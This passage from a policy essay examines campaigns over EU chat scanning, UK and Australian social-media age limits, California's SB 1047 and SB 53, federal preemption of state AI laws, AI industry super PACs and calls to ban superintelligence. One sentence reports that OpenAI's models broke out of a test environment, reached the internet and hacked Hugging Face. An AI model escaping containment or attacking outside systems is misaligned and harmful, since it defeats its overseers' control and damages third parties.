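|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 11 | Support a shorter, narrower extension | 458 | 103 | Passed |
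| March 26 | Extend the temporary law | 228 | 311 | Failed |
| July | Use an urgent procedure for a new version | 331 | 304 | Passed |
| July 9 | Reject the governments' version | 314 | 276 | Failed; needed 360 |
| July 9 | Reject the version as amended by MEPs | 276 | 286 | Failed |

The European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* explains that in March, MEPs were willing to extend the law until August 2027 if it was more targeted. The governments would not accept the limits, so the talks failed. The Parliament then rejected the extension, according to its official record, *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026), and the law expired.

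The Council sent the proposal back for a second reading. A simple majority had been enough to defeat the extension at first reading, but opponents now needed an absolute majority of all MEPs, including those who were absent. The European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026) puts that threshold at 360. Opponents lost with 314 votes, three more than in March and 38 more than the other side.

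They did win an amendment that excludes any communication "to which end-to-end encryption is, has been or will be applied." This has little effect on the companies' servers, where they can't read encrypted messages anyway, but it prevents them from relying on the law to scan messages on people's phones. The governments accepted the amendment in late July. France welcomed the extension but recorded its "serious concern" about the Parliament's amendment, in minutes published by the Council of the EU (2026). The revived law lasts until April 3, 2028, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026).

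Fight Chat Control was still supplying addresses during the July votes. That Privacy Guy sent the survivor's letter to 836 of those addresses and urged readers to write too. More MEPs supported the campaigners than opposed them, but the second-reading rule had removed the advantage that opponents of a law usually have.

The permanent law remained unsettled at the start of December 2026. Governments want to let companies choose to scan everyone, while the Parliament wants to make them scan particular suspects (Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*). A negotiating round in late September ended without a deal on scanning. Patrick Breyer, a former Pirate Party MEP, thanked civil society for its pressure (Breyer (2026), in *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update*), but as one of the law's leading opponents he has an interest in crediting it. The Parliament's negotiators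 were also defending a position that predates Fight Chat Control. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, defended it on legal grounds, saying courts would strike down any text that allowed mass surveillance (Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*).

Ireland, which then held the Council presidency, considered bypassing those negotiators and talking to the leaders of the Parliament's political groups, according to a German diplomatic cable that Rudl describes. Ireland denied contacting the leaders. A leaked proposal then showed that Ireland wanted to drop the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. German lawyers warned that this could permit client-side scanning after all (Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). Campaigners said the interior ministry now supported voluntary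 scanning of everyone, so they wrote to Hubig to remind her of her government's 2025 promise. Negotiators hoped that the round they had scheduled for December 8 would be the last.

### The petition to repeal the Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 already imposes duties that EU campaigners feared, including age checks. It requires services where users share content to assess and reduce the risk of illegal material. Since July 2025, sites with pornography or certain other material harmful to children have had to keep under-18s from seeing it, usually by checking users' ages.

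Alex Baynham started a petition to repeal the Act because he worried that volunteer-run forums for hobbies such as trains, video games and hamsters could not afford to comply. Far more people signed after the age checks began, and the final count was 550,137, according to the UK Parliament's *Repeal the Online Safety Act* (2025). Many of the later signers probably cared more about having to prove their age than about forums.

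On July 28, three days after the age checks started, the government replied that it had "no plans to repeal" the Act. It said low-risk sites needed only a few basic measures, such as clear terms, a way to complain, and a named person responsible for compliance. It refused to give small sites a blanket exemption because some of the most dangerous sites, including forums that encourage suicide, are small.

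Parliament debated the petition on December 15, 2025, in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where MPs can't vote on the subject. Beforehand, the Open Rights Group, a British digital-rights organization, gave people a tool to ask their MPs to attend (*Tell your MP to attend the debate on the Online Safety Act*, 2025). The Internet Society's *Briefing* (2025) suggested that MPs ask why outside companies were checking ages without enough guarantees for people's data. The concern was realistic, since the chat service Discord had announced that October that hackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents through an outside contractor.

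Lewis Atkinson, the Labour MP who opened the debate, took the forums' complaint seriously. The administrator of a Sunderland football forum had told him that he had nearly closed the site when the law took effect. Atkinson said about 300 small forums had reportedly shut or moved to larger platforms. Another Labour MP, Anneliese Dodds, looked into some of these cases and found that one forum encouraged suicide and another site had closed only part of its service (Parallel Parliament's *Westminster Hall* (2025)).

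Atkinson was much less sympathetic to the objection to age checks. He cited a survey by England's Children's Commissioner in which 70% of the young people who answered had seen online pornography. They first saw it at an average age of 13. Eight of the ten main sources were social media or networking sites, so checks on pornography sites alone would miss most of the problem. He also cited a poll in which 69% of the public supported age checks.

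During the debate, MPs asked for more regulation, especially of AI chatbots. The minister, Ian Murray, said the government would "not hesitate to go further if necessary" (Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2025)). Parliament has not repealed the Act.

The petition received an official reply and a debate, which is all the rules require. It combined complaints about the burden on hobby forums and about age checks, which needed different remedies. Parliament could simplify the paperwork for hobby forums and still keep the age checks. Atkinson described reform as the realistic option. A petition to exempt low-risk forums might have attracted fewer signatures, but many MPs were willing to discuss such an exemption.

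### Australia's age limit

Two Australian campaigns began in May 2024. The radio presenter Michael Wipfli, known as Wippa, and the film producer Rob Galluzzo started 36 Months, named after the time between a child's 13th and 16th birthdays. They wanted to raise the minimum age for social media from 13 to 16 and collected about 127,000 signatures. News Corp Australia, the country's largest newspaper publisher, ran Let Them Be Kids, whose petition gathered about 54,000 signatures. Both campaigns highlighted parents who linked a child's death or illness to social media.

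Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was one of the companies News Corp was criticizing. It had announced in March that it would stop paying Australian publishers for news. That gave News Corp a commercial reason to run hostile stories, but it doesn't explain why so many parents agreed with them.

Politicians needed little public pressure to act. The state government of South Australia was already working on its own age limit, and the leader of the federal opposition promised a national one in June. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced in September that he would legislate. The bill reached Parliament on November 21 and passed about a week later, by 102 to 13 in the House of Representatives and 34 to 19 in the Senate. Platforms that don't take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts face fines of up to A$49.5 million.

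Opponents also wrote in large numbers. The Senate gave the public one day to comment, and about 15,000 submissions arrived after Elon Musk, who owns X, attacked the bill. More than 100 academics and organizations had earlier signed a letter arguing that a ban was too blunt because it would deprive children of the benefits of social media and give companies less reason to make their products safe. Both main parties supported the bill, so neither the submissions nor the letter had much effect. The petitions probably had more influence on how quickly Australia acted and its choice of 16 as the minimum age than on whether it acted at all.

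The limit took effect on December 10, 2025. In January the government said platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Some children had several accounts or opened new ones, so this figure doesn't show how many stopped using social media.

### British parents ask for the same rule

Daisy Greenwell, a mother from Suffolk, started Smartphone Free Childhood as a small WhatsApp group with a friend. On January 13, 2026, her campaign began asking supporters to write to their MPs for an age limit like Australia's. The average MP received about 350 emails in a week, according to the BBC's *Why are parents flooding MPs with demands to ban social media?* That is roughly 227,000 emails across 650 MPs, fewer than half the number of signatures on the repeal petition.

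Smartphone Free Childhood's *Raise the Age Campaign* offered a way to "Email your MP in 30 seconds." The parents' forum Mumsnet also ran a campaign with a template email, and encouraged people to add a sentence or two about their families (Evans (2026)). The Conservative MP Mims Davies wrote in a statement on the ban that she had received more than 700 emails from her constituency by February 6. Her party already supported the age limit, so the emails gave her evidence for a position she held before they arrived.

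Lord Nash, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, proposed an amendment to the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill that would have blocked under-16s from social media within a year. Twenty-six public figures and campaigners from 13 organizations urged the party leaders to support it in Parentkind's *Social Media Ban Joint Letter* (2026). Full Fact's *Banning social media for under-16s could create more problems than it solves* (2026) noted that by January 22 the Lords had voted for the amendment and more than 60 Labour MPs had backed a ban.

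Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, opposed the ban but agreed that parents were right to be angry with the companies. Bereaved parents agreed about the harm but were divided over whether removing children from the platforms would reduce it. In a joint statement, some bereaved families and several children's and online safety organizations rejected the ban, calling blanket bans "a blunt response" that would not bring the improvement in safety children needed (Privacy Laws & Business' *Government consults on social media ban for under 16s*). Other bereaved parents urged MPs to vote for the ban immediately (The Independent's *Bereaved parents urge MPs to vote for social media ban for under-16s*, 2026).

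The government at first resisted the Lords' amendment, proposing instead to give ministers broad powers to restrict social media after a consultation. The House of Commons rejected the amendment three times, and on April 27 the Lords sent it back for a fourth time. The government needed the rest of the bill to pass, and that day the minister Olivia Bailey promised MPs that the government would impose some kind of age or feature limit whatever the consultation found (LBC's *Social media platforms to face ‘some form of age limit or restriction’* (2026)). The final Act requires the minister to act after the consultation, replacing the earlier text's "may" with "must" (Lewis Silkin's *UK government commits to introducing social media restrictions for children* (2026)).

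On June 15 the government announced a ban on social media for under-16s. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026) cites 116,000 responses to the consultation and support from nine in ten parents. Smartphone Free Childhood had published a guide to answering the consultation, so its supporters were probably overrepresented among the respondents.

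In December the government published the regulations, and the limit takes effect on May 26, 2027. The government expects the regulations to cover YouTube, Instagram, TikTok, Reddit, Discord and others, while messaging and educational apps stay open to children (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Childhood first*, 2026).

The emails alone didn't change the government's mind, since the Commons repeatedly rejected the ban in the months after they arrived. The Lords' persistence had the most direct effect. But ministers could have won a standoff over an unpopular amendment much more easily, and the emails helped show MPs in every party that voters cared about this one. Supporters could also point to Australia to argue that a ban was practical, although Newswav's *Social media restrictions for children need to stand test of time* (2026) mentions doubts about how well it had worked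 there.

### Stopping, repealing and passing

| Campaign | Harm described | Who was asked to act | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight Chat Control | Surveillance of everyone and weaker encryption | National officials and MEPs | Stop a proposal | Governments dropped mandatory scanning; voluntary scanning returned |
| UK repeal petition | Hobby forums closing; later, age checks | The government and Parliament | Repeal a law | A reply and a debate, but no repeal |
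| 36 Months and Let Them Be Kids | Damage to children's mental health | Australia's federal government | Pass a law | Law passed in 2024 |
| Smartphone Free Childhood and Mumsnet | Addictive design and harmful content | Each parent's own MP | Pass a law | Limit due in May 2027 |

The number of participants is a poor predictor of these results. The British repeal petition collected signatures equal to about 0.8% of the population, compared with about 0.5% for 36 Months in Australia, yet only the Australian campaign got the law it wanted. Public opinion and the main parties' positions fit the results better. In both countries, most people and several leading politicians already favored stronger protection for children. The campaigns for age limits sped up a change that was likely to win a majority, while Baynham needed Parliament to undo a law it had recently passed and still supported.

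Fight Chat Control needed the least from officials. Undecided governments could satisfy it by withholding their votes while still saying they opposed child abuse. Passing a new rule is usually harder, but the British parents had the Lords on their side, who could delay a bill the government wanted. The repeal campaigners had no comparable bill and no ally who could force a vote.

The campaigns also described harm differently. Supporters of age limits could point to particular children and to the companies they held responsible. Opponents of scanning mostly warned about what a government or hacker might do later, which is harder to illustrate even if the risk is serious. Fight Chat Control partly overcame this difficulty because anyone who uses a messaging app could imagine a stranger reading their messages. The repeal campaigners also had concrete cases, such as the closure of a hamster forum,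 but these were unlikely to persuade people as much as a bereaved parent's account.

The British age limit is also likely to require more adults to prove their age, which many of the petition's signers objected to. A platform can't exclude 15-year-olds without some way of telling them apart from adults.

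## State AI laws in the United States: SB 1047 and federal preemption

The British parents had allies in the House of Lords who kept the age limit under consideration while ministers resisted it. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest AI models, passed both houses of the legislature, but its supporters had no such ally when the governor vetoed it. A year later, defenders of state AI laws had an easier task because they only needed Congress not to override those laws. On July 1, 2025, the US Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year freeze on them.

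### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train, as well as expensive modifications of such models. Few if any models on the market were that large, so the bill mostly targeted the next generation of models.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a plan for testing whether it could cause "critical harms." These included mass casualties from biological or chemical weapons and at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially helping to cause such harm.

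The main dispute was over whether developers should be responsible for what other people did with their models. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run and alter it. Opponents said no company would publish weights if it might be held responsible for every later misuse. Supporters replied that the bill required only reasonable care, and that its shutdown requirement applied only to copies the developer still controlled.

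Wiener weakened the bill in August by dropping a planned state agency and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before a model had caused harm. Anthropic, which had asked for changes like these, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it.

### Letters to one governor

Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth group now called Encode AI. They ran a website that collected endorsements. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a letter supporting the bill. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies and more than 100 actors and filmmakers signed separate letters supporting it.

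The startup investor Y Combinator organized a letter against SB 1047 from more than 100 startups. The website StopSB1047, reportedly backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave visitors a ready-made letter to send. Eight of California's Democrats in the US House asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed, and former House speaker Nancy Pelosi also opposed it.

Each side accused the other of serving its funders. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had given millions of dollars to the Center for AI Safety, the action fund's sister organization. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in AI companies that the bill might have affected. The companies had the more direct financial interest, but neither campaign was spontaneous.

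The fight over SB 1047 was also small compared with the one over SOPA. The letters that got the most attention came from people whose names Newsom would recognize. After the legislature passed the bill on August 29, he was the only person left to persuade. He vetoed it on September 29. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost when smaller ones used in risky settings could be just as dangerous, so it might give the public a false sense of security. Legislators could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but they had not overridden any governor since 1980.

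Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047, that it focused on the largest models, doesn't fit well with his decision to sign SB 53 a year later, since SB 53 also singles them out. He probably cared more about SB 53's lighter duties than about the size threshold.

### The law that passed

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to recommend rules for advanced AI. The group's June 2025 report favored transparency, and Wiener based SB 53 on that advice. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025.

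| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (law since 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Developers of similarly large models with annual revenue over $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write it and follow it | Publish it and follow it |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
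| Reporting a safety incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, more for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers. Anthropic endorsed it before the final vote, and the rest of the industry fought it much less fiercely than it had fought SB 1047. A $1 million fine is small for a company with $500 million in revenue, and large developers already published safety plans of some kind. The law mainly makes them keep doing so and lets the state punish them if they ignore their plans.

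The 2024 letters may have helped indirectly by making it awkward for Newsom to do nothing. But Wiener got a law passed by removing the provisions the companies disliked most rather than by mobilizing more supporters.

### A petition against the ten-year freeze

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year freeze on state AI laws to President Trump's tax and spending package, the One Big Beautiful Bill. With a few exemptions, it would have barred states from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems." The House passed the package by one vote on May 22.

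Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that lobbies for AI rules, joined two older campaign groups, Accountable Tech and Public Citizen, to start a petition against federal preemption of state AI laws. It gathered 25,000 signatures in two weeks, according to MacKenzie's *Coalition Petition Effort Opposes State AI Law Preemption*. Axios reported the announcement on June 4 and quoted the petition's appeal on behalf of young people facing online threats, older people targeted by AI scams, and workers. By June 17 the petition had more than 60,000 signatures, according to Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* (2025). By then, Common Sense Media and Consumer Reports were helping to coordinate it, and its supporters included several parents' groups.

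The petition's 60,000 signatures are a small number for the United States. A British petition to repeal the Online Safety Act received nine times as many in a country with a fifth of the population. If the American signers were spread in proportion to population, about 1,300 lived in Tennessee, the state of Marsha Blackburn, the senator who turned out to matter most.

The organizers also cited a poll Common Sense Media conducted with the firm Echelon Insights, in which 81% of voters agreed that AI was exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade." The wording encourages agreement and leaves out the case for a single national rule. A more neutral question would probably have found less opposition, though three-quarters of voters in the same poll also wanted both the states and the federal government involved.

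### Why the Senate voted 99–1

Republicans were using a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The Byrd Rule bars provisions with little connection to the budget from such bills, and it could have blocked the freeze on state AI laws. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore rewrote the freeze as a condition on federal broadband money. States that enforced AI laws would lose access to some of the funds.

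This solved the procedural problem, but Cruz needed the votes of nearly every Republican. Democrats held 47 seats, so they could remove the freeze if four Republicans joined them.

Many of the objections came from people those Republicans listened to. In May, 40 state attorneys general from both parties had asked Congress to drop the freeze. On June 27, 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, made the same request. State officials were defending their own power to legislate, and a Republican senator could side with them without appearing to attack business or the president.

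Child-safety groups argued that the freeze would block laws against AI-generated sexual images and dangerous chatbots. The music industry did not want to lose the ELVIS Act, which Tennessee had passed in 2024 to protect singers from AI imitations of their voices. Blackburn, who represents Nashville's musicians and had spent years on a children's online safety bill, cared about both subjects.

On June 29, Blackburn and Cruz agreed to shorten the freeze to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses, as long as those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics pointed out that companies could use that phrase to challenge almost any state law. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to remove the freeze. The Senate voted to remove it before dawn on July 1, with only Thom Tillis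 of North Carolina voting to keep it.

The margin overstates how strongly senators opposed the freeze, since even Cruz voted to remove his own provision. Once Blackburn had withdrawn her support, the freeze was going to fail, and its supporters gained nothing by going on record for it.

The petition probably had only a small direct effect. Republican governors and Nashville's music industry had more influence over the senators who could decide the matter, and Blackburn explained her reversal by the need to protect children and creators. The wider campaign helped by drawing attention to one clause in an enormous bill. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said in June that she had voted for the House bill without knowing the freeze was in it and would have voted no had she known. The House had passed the bill by one vote, so her objection was a serious problem for House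 leaders.

### Preemption by other means

Supporters of preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, tried again within months. Republican lawmakers were circulating new language in November 2025 (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). House leaders considered adding it to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes, but left it out.

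Trump then signed an executive order on December 11. It told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some leftover broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration had to persuade judges or pressure the states.

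In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, sought comments on a statement suggesting that existing federal law overrides parts of laws like Colorado's AI Act. EPIC answered that the commission has no such power. The statement was still a proposal in late November, and courts had not settled whether the administration's legal theory is right.

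By June 2026, states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warnings, but with narrower bills on subjects such as chatbots for children, hiring software and catastrophic risks, as Levy reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). New York had already adopted the RAISE Act, a safety law similar to SB 53. In Utah, the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, to drop an AI transparency bill. He made the pressure part of his campaign for the state Senate and won his June race, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

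Colorado's 2024 AI Act was meant to prevent discrimination by automated systems, for example in hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement built mainly around notifying people, which in EPIC's view dropped important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits were not the only reason for the change, because Polis had doubts when he signed the original law and the legislature had already delayed it. Still, a company or administration that can't get preemption through Congress may get some of the same result by making a state law expensive to defend.

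### The 2026 bills and Anthropic's leaked draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the most ambitious federal bill, the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In return, the largest developers would have faced audits twice a year. Labor unions and consumer groups objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

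Campaigners had a more precise target than in 2025. MacKenzie's *Voters Warn Trahan* reports that ARI, Demand Progress, Public Citizen and others gathered more than 3,800 signatures from Massachusetts voters urging Trahan not to cosponsor preemption. A local chapter of the progressive network Indivisible took part. The signers addressed only Trahan, the Democrat whose support made the bill bipartisan, though only about 420 of them would live in each district if they were spread evenly over the state's nine.

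In July, Trahan cosponsored a bill anyway, joining Obernolte and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, on the FRONTIER Act, a shorter bill drawn from the June draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It would require the biggest developers to publish risk plans, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents, with lighter duties for smaller developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

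The preemption clause is narrower too. States could not put "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still regulate the companies and people who use AI, protect minors, and set terms for state purchases. But those three restricted areas cover most of what SB 53 does, so the clause would still limit California's ability to strengthen its safety law.

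Anthropic then drew criticism from groups that usually regard it as an ally. On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not have required outside evaluators of AI models to have a license, and it would have let the government block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. It would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the company conceded the bill's preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

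The critics got that promise without a petition. Anthropic presents itself as the safety-minded AI company and had backed SB 53, so a complaint from safety groups threatened its reputation in a way it would not have for most companies. A promise to redraft is also easy to make, particularly when nobody has introduced the bill.

On November 19, Trahan published an explanation of the FRONTIER Act that called for "floor preemption," which would override weaker state laws but keep those that protect people more. This is close to what the petitioners wanted, though they had asked her not to cosponsor at all. They may have influenced her, but her own party had rejected the June draft. Democrats had also just won majorities in the House and Senate, as Hallas reported in *DNC chair says 'big tent' take in midterm sweep could fuel 2028* (2026), so she no longer needed to offer Republicans as much.

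A federal floor, which would let states set stricter rules, is hard to apply when a state law is stricter in some respects and looser in others. A state might demand incident reports sooner than the federal law but exempt more companies, and Congress would have to say who decides whether that law counts as more protective. The technology industry would also lose much of what it wants from a federal law. The trade association CCIA argues for one national rulebook, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but under a floor companies would still have to comply with every stricter state law.

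As of early December 2026, no federal statute preempts state AI laws in general. The FRONTIER Act will expire in January unless Congress passes it. The new Democratic majorities can block a broad freeze on state AI laws, and Trump can veto federal minimum standards that he considers too strict. Without a compromise, state laws will stay in force, and the lawsuits and funding threats under the executive order will continue.

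### Defending a rule and winning one

The opponents of SB 1047 and the opponents of the federal freeze had little in common politically, but both had the advantage of defending existing law. That advantage is enough to explain why the broad cause of AI regulation lost the first fight and won the second, although public concern about AI may well have grown between the veto and the Senate vote.

The coalition against the freeze was also easier to build. A governor who disliked AI regulation could join because the freeze took power from governors. The music industry could join to save one law about voices, and parents' groups to save laws about chatbots. They did not have to agree on what a good AI law would contain. Supporters of a new safety rule have to agree on its contents, and each choice loses some allies. Wiener's amendments to SB 1047, for example, won over Anthropic but not OpenAI.

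The Senate vote left room for new rules. Three months later, Newsom signed SB 53, which California could not have enforced under the House version of the freeze. But the people who signed the petition in May had asked only for states to remain free to act. Enacting a safety law also required a legislator willing to write a second bill and a governor who had, in effect, told him how much regulation he would accept.

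### The AI industry's political committees

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads ARI, also turned to election spending, which doesn't depend on signatures. He and the former Republican congressman Chris Stewart started Public First, a network of super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

Public First was a response to Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 and supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave Leading the Future $25 million each, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also large donors. By April 2026, Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised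 more than $140 million, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported. By June, federal filings showed a little over $75 million for Leading the Future, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Some of the difference may be pledges or money held by affiliates.

Anthropic announced $20 million in February 2026 for Public First Action, a nonprofit that opposes freezing state laws without adequate federal safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the Public First network. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic has given the nonprofit money on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. The condition has limited effect because a gift that pays for policy advertising can free other donors' money for campaigns.

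The two networks' largest fight was over Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge's analysis of federal filings puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or two-fifths of everything the networks spent on primaries, while Fortune (2026) put it at $27 million. Bores finished second. The spending against him may have caused his defeat, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and promised in his victory speech not to take his cues from either company.

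AI and cryptocurrency committees also spent heavily in the Illinois primaries in March and often lost, Fortune reported. By late October, only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which had helped run the petition against the freeze, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people hated data centers. Claypool isn't neutral, but voters later rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

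Among candidates in competitive general elections, Leading the Future spent the most on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Its affiliates spent $4.8 million on her by Stan's count, but she lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, backed Republicans in close Senate races in Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas, and all four lost, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

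The committees that favored regulation did only somewhat better. Public First spent $600,000 against a Colorado Republican, Gabe Evans, who lost his seat to Manny Rutinel. It also spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama, but he lost in November.

These results are weak evidence of how voters judged AI regulation, because Democrats did well almost everywhere and both networks had backed Republicans who lost. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) counts $18.5 million from pro-AI groups for Republicans and $11 million for Democrats, so the industry had more to lose from a Democratic year. Opposition to data centers probably also hurt the industry. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that this opposition shaped several key races.

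A political committee's overall win rate is a poor measure of its influence because it includes races its candidates were already expected to win. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) found that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency committee that Leading the Future resembles, won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future put most of its $10 million in general election spending into safe seats, where money can't change the result.

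Money spent on safe seats may still buy influence. The winner may take a donor's call, or may hesitate to take positions that would attract opposition spending, as Alex Bores did. A petition provides neither kind of influence, but it also doesn't give an opponent a billionaire to campaign against, as Fiefia did in Utah. AI committees on all sides spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, or about $1.2 million per seat. Leading the Future has just over $20 million left and still doesn't have the national law it wants.

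## The September 2026 alarm over superintelligence

The groups fighting over state AI laws argued mostly about who should regulate AI and how strictly. A separate campaign wants governments to forbid superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. It had little influence in Congress until September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just quit Anthropic, posted a warning that AI could kill everyone. The post got more than 100 million views within days, and dozens of members of Congress called for action. The House then left for its election recess a day early without voting on an AI safety bill.

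### Earlier appeals

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists backed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The letter also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. No major lab paused, and no government imposed a moratorium.

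FLI tried again in October 2025 with a much shorter statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. More than 100,000 people signed, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, and former Obama national security adviser Susan Rice. The range of signers made the statement hard to dismiss as partisan. But it wasn't tied to a bill, set no deadline, and didn't require any official to respond.

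PauseAI, an international group that wants to halt the most advanced AI development, has organized street protests. Its largest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology entrepreneur on the forum LessWrong. The organizers called the protest a major step forward.

Some heads of AI companies had already said they would accept a slowdown under certain conditions. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. In February, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said much the same about other countries. Each could keep going as long as the others did. Unlike an open letter, a law could change that, at least for companies in the same country.

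### Two bills that came before the post

Congress already had proposals to work with when Coxon posted. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and AI models. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, responded by introducing the *AI Kill Switch Act* on July 23 (U.S. Congress, 2026).

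Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, five days before Coxon's post. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
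|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down the most powerful systems | Never develop or deploy superintelligence; pause advanced development until safety rules exist |
| Who enforces it | The Department of Homeland Security | A new cabinet-level AI agency |
| Penalties | Up to $20 million per violation | Up to 20 years in prison; a "corporate death penalty" for companies |
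| International policy | None announced | Seek agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere |

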